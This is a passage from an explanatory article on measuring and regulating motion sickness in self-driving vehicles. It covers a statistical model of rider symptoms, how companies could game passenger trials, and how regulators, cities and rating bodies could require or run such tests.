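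Bos and colleagues analysed the TNO experiments with a type of model that could provide the link:

p(MISC > c) = 1 − Φ(ϑ_c − s)

Here p is the share of riders whose symptoms exceed level c, and s is the sum of the effects of the motion, the time and the riders' characteristics. The threshold ϑ_c is higher for more severe symptoms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between ϑ_c and s into a share. If 10% of riders exceed the level, the gap is 1.28. An update that raised s by 0.2 would narrow the gap to 1.08 and increase the share to 14%, while one that lowered s by 0.2 would reduce the share to 7%.

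The company would run the old and new software many times on the same routes, or in the same simulated traffic, and compare the doses. If the new dose was no higher and the motion had similar frequencies, the earlier trial would still apply. The company would need to test new riders if the dose rose above the range tested, if the motion shifted in frequency (for example, from 0.1 to 0.4 Hz), or if the company changed the seats or screens.

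Nobody seems to have published such a validation for self-driving vehicles. Until someone does, a lower dose is a reason to expect less sickness, but it can't replace a trial.

### How companies could game it

The easiest way for a company to cheat would be to leave highly susceptible people out of the test. In the earlier example, where 10% of the public would get sick, the vehicle would pass a test with 29 properly chosen riders less than 5% of the time. If the company left out highly susceptible people, the vehicle would pass 48% of the time.

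A company could also repeat the trial until it passed. If the true share were 10%, ten trials of 29 riders would give it a 38% chance of passing at least once. Companies should therefore have to announce trials in advance and publish all results.

If the test route is public, engineers could tune the software for it. Testers could instead choose routes at random from recent passenger trips and compare the dose in the test with the dose in everyday service.

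Driving slowly is less clearly cheating, because it does reduce sickness. ASEAN NCAP takes off half a point if a car stays below a motorway's minimum speed for more than 30 seconds in free-flowing traffic, but city streets rarely have a minimum speed. A simpler rule would let the software take at most 10% longer than the human drivers. By the earlier calculation, driving that much more slowly cuts the dose by only about 13%, so a vehicle with a much lower dose than the human drivers' would also have to be driving better.

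### Who could require it

Regulators could require data from every company, but a pass mark would be hard to defend before anyone has validated the motion sickness dose. They could start by improving the records of stops that passengers request. Vehicles approved under the EU rules must already record when they begin such a stop, and "feeling sick" could become one of the standard reasons for it.

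A city that pays for driverless shuttles could ask for the two-part report in its contract and choose a route that its residents use. It wouldn't have to wait for a national rule. But if every city designed its own test, nobody could compare the results, which is why Diels and colleagues want common protocols.

Voluntary certificates already exist. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland's Chinese arm announced that it had certified the carsickness relief system of the Luxeed V9, a people carrier (TÜV莱茵, 2026). Certificates can encourage manufacturers to work on motion sickness, but a manufacturer whose car does badly has no reason to publish the result.

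Rating bodies could publish bad results as well as good ones, and some already rate comfort. A new Chinese rating for quietness and vibration covers 38 everyday situations and combines measurements with people's impressions, according to the Tianjin radio broadcaster 天津广播 (2026). Another Chinese rating body, 中汽测评, launched a chassis rating in June 2026 that includes comfort (新浪汽车, 2026). In a survey by the same body, more than 68% of people said they had felt carsick at some time, according to 中金在线's *CCRT调研：超68%用户中招，选车别忽视这个隐形痛点* (2026). This suggests that many buyers would understand a carsickness rating, though it doesn't show how often they feel sick.

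A rating body could test a robotaxi service largely without the company's help. It could book ordinary rides, put its own motion sensor in the cabin and ask riders for their MISC scores. It would need the company's records mainly to judge whether an emergency stop was justified.
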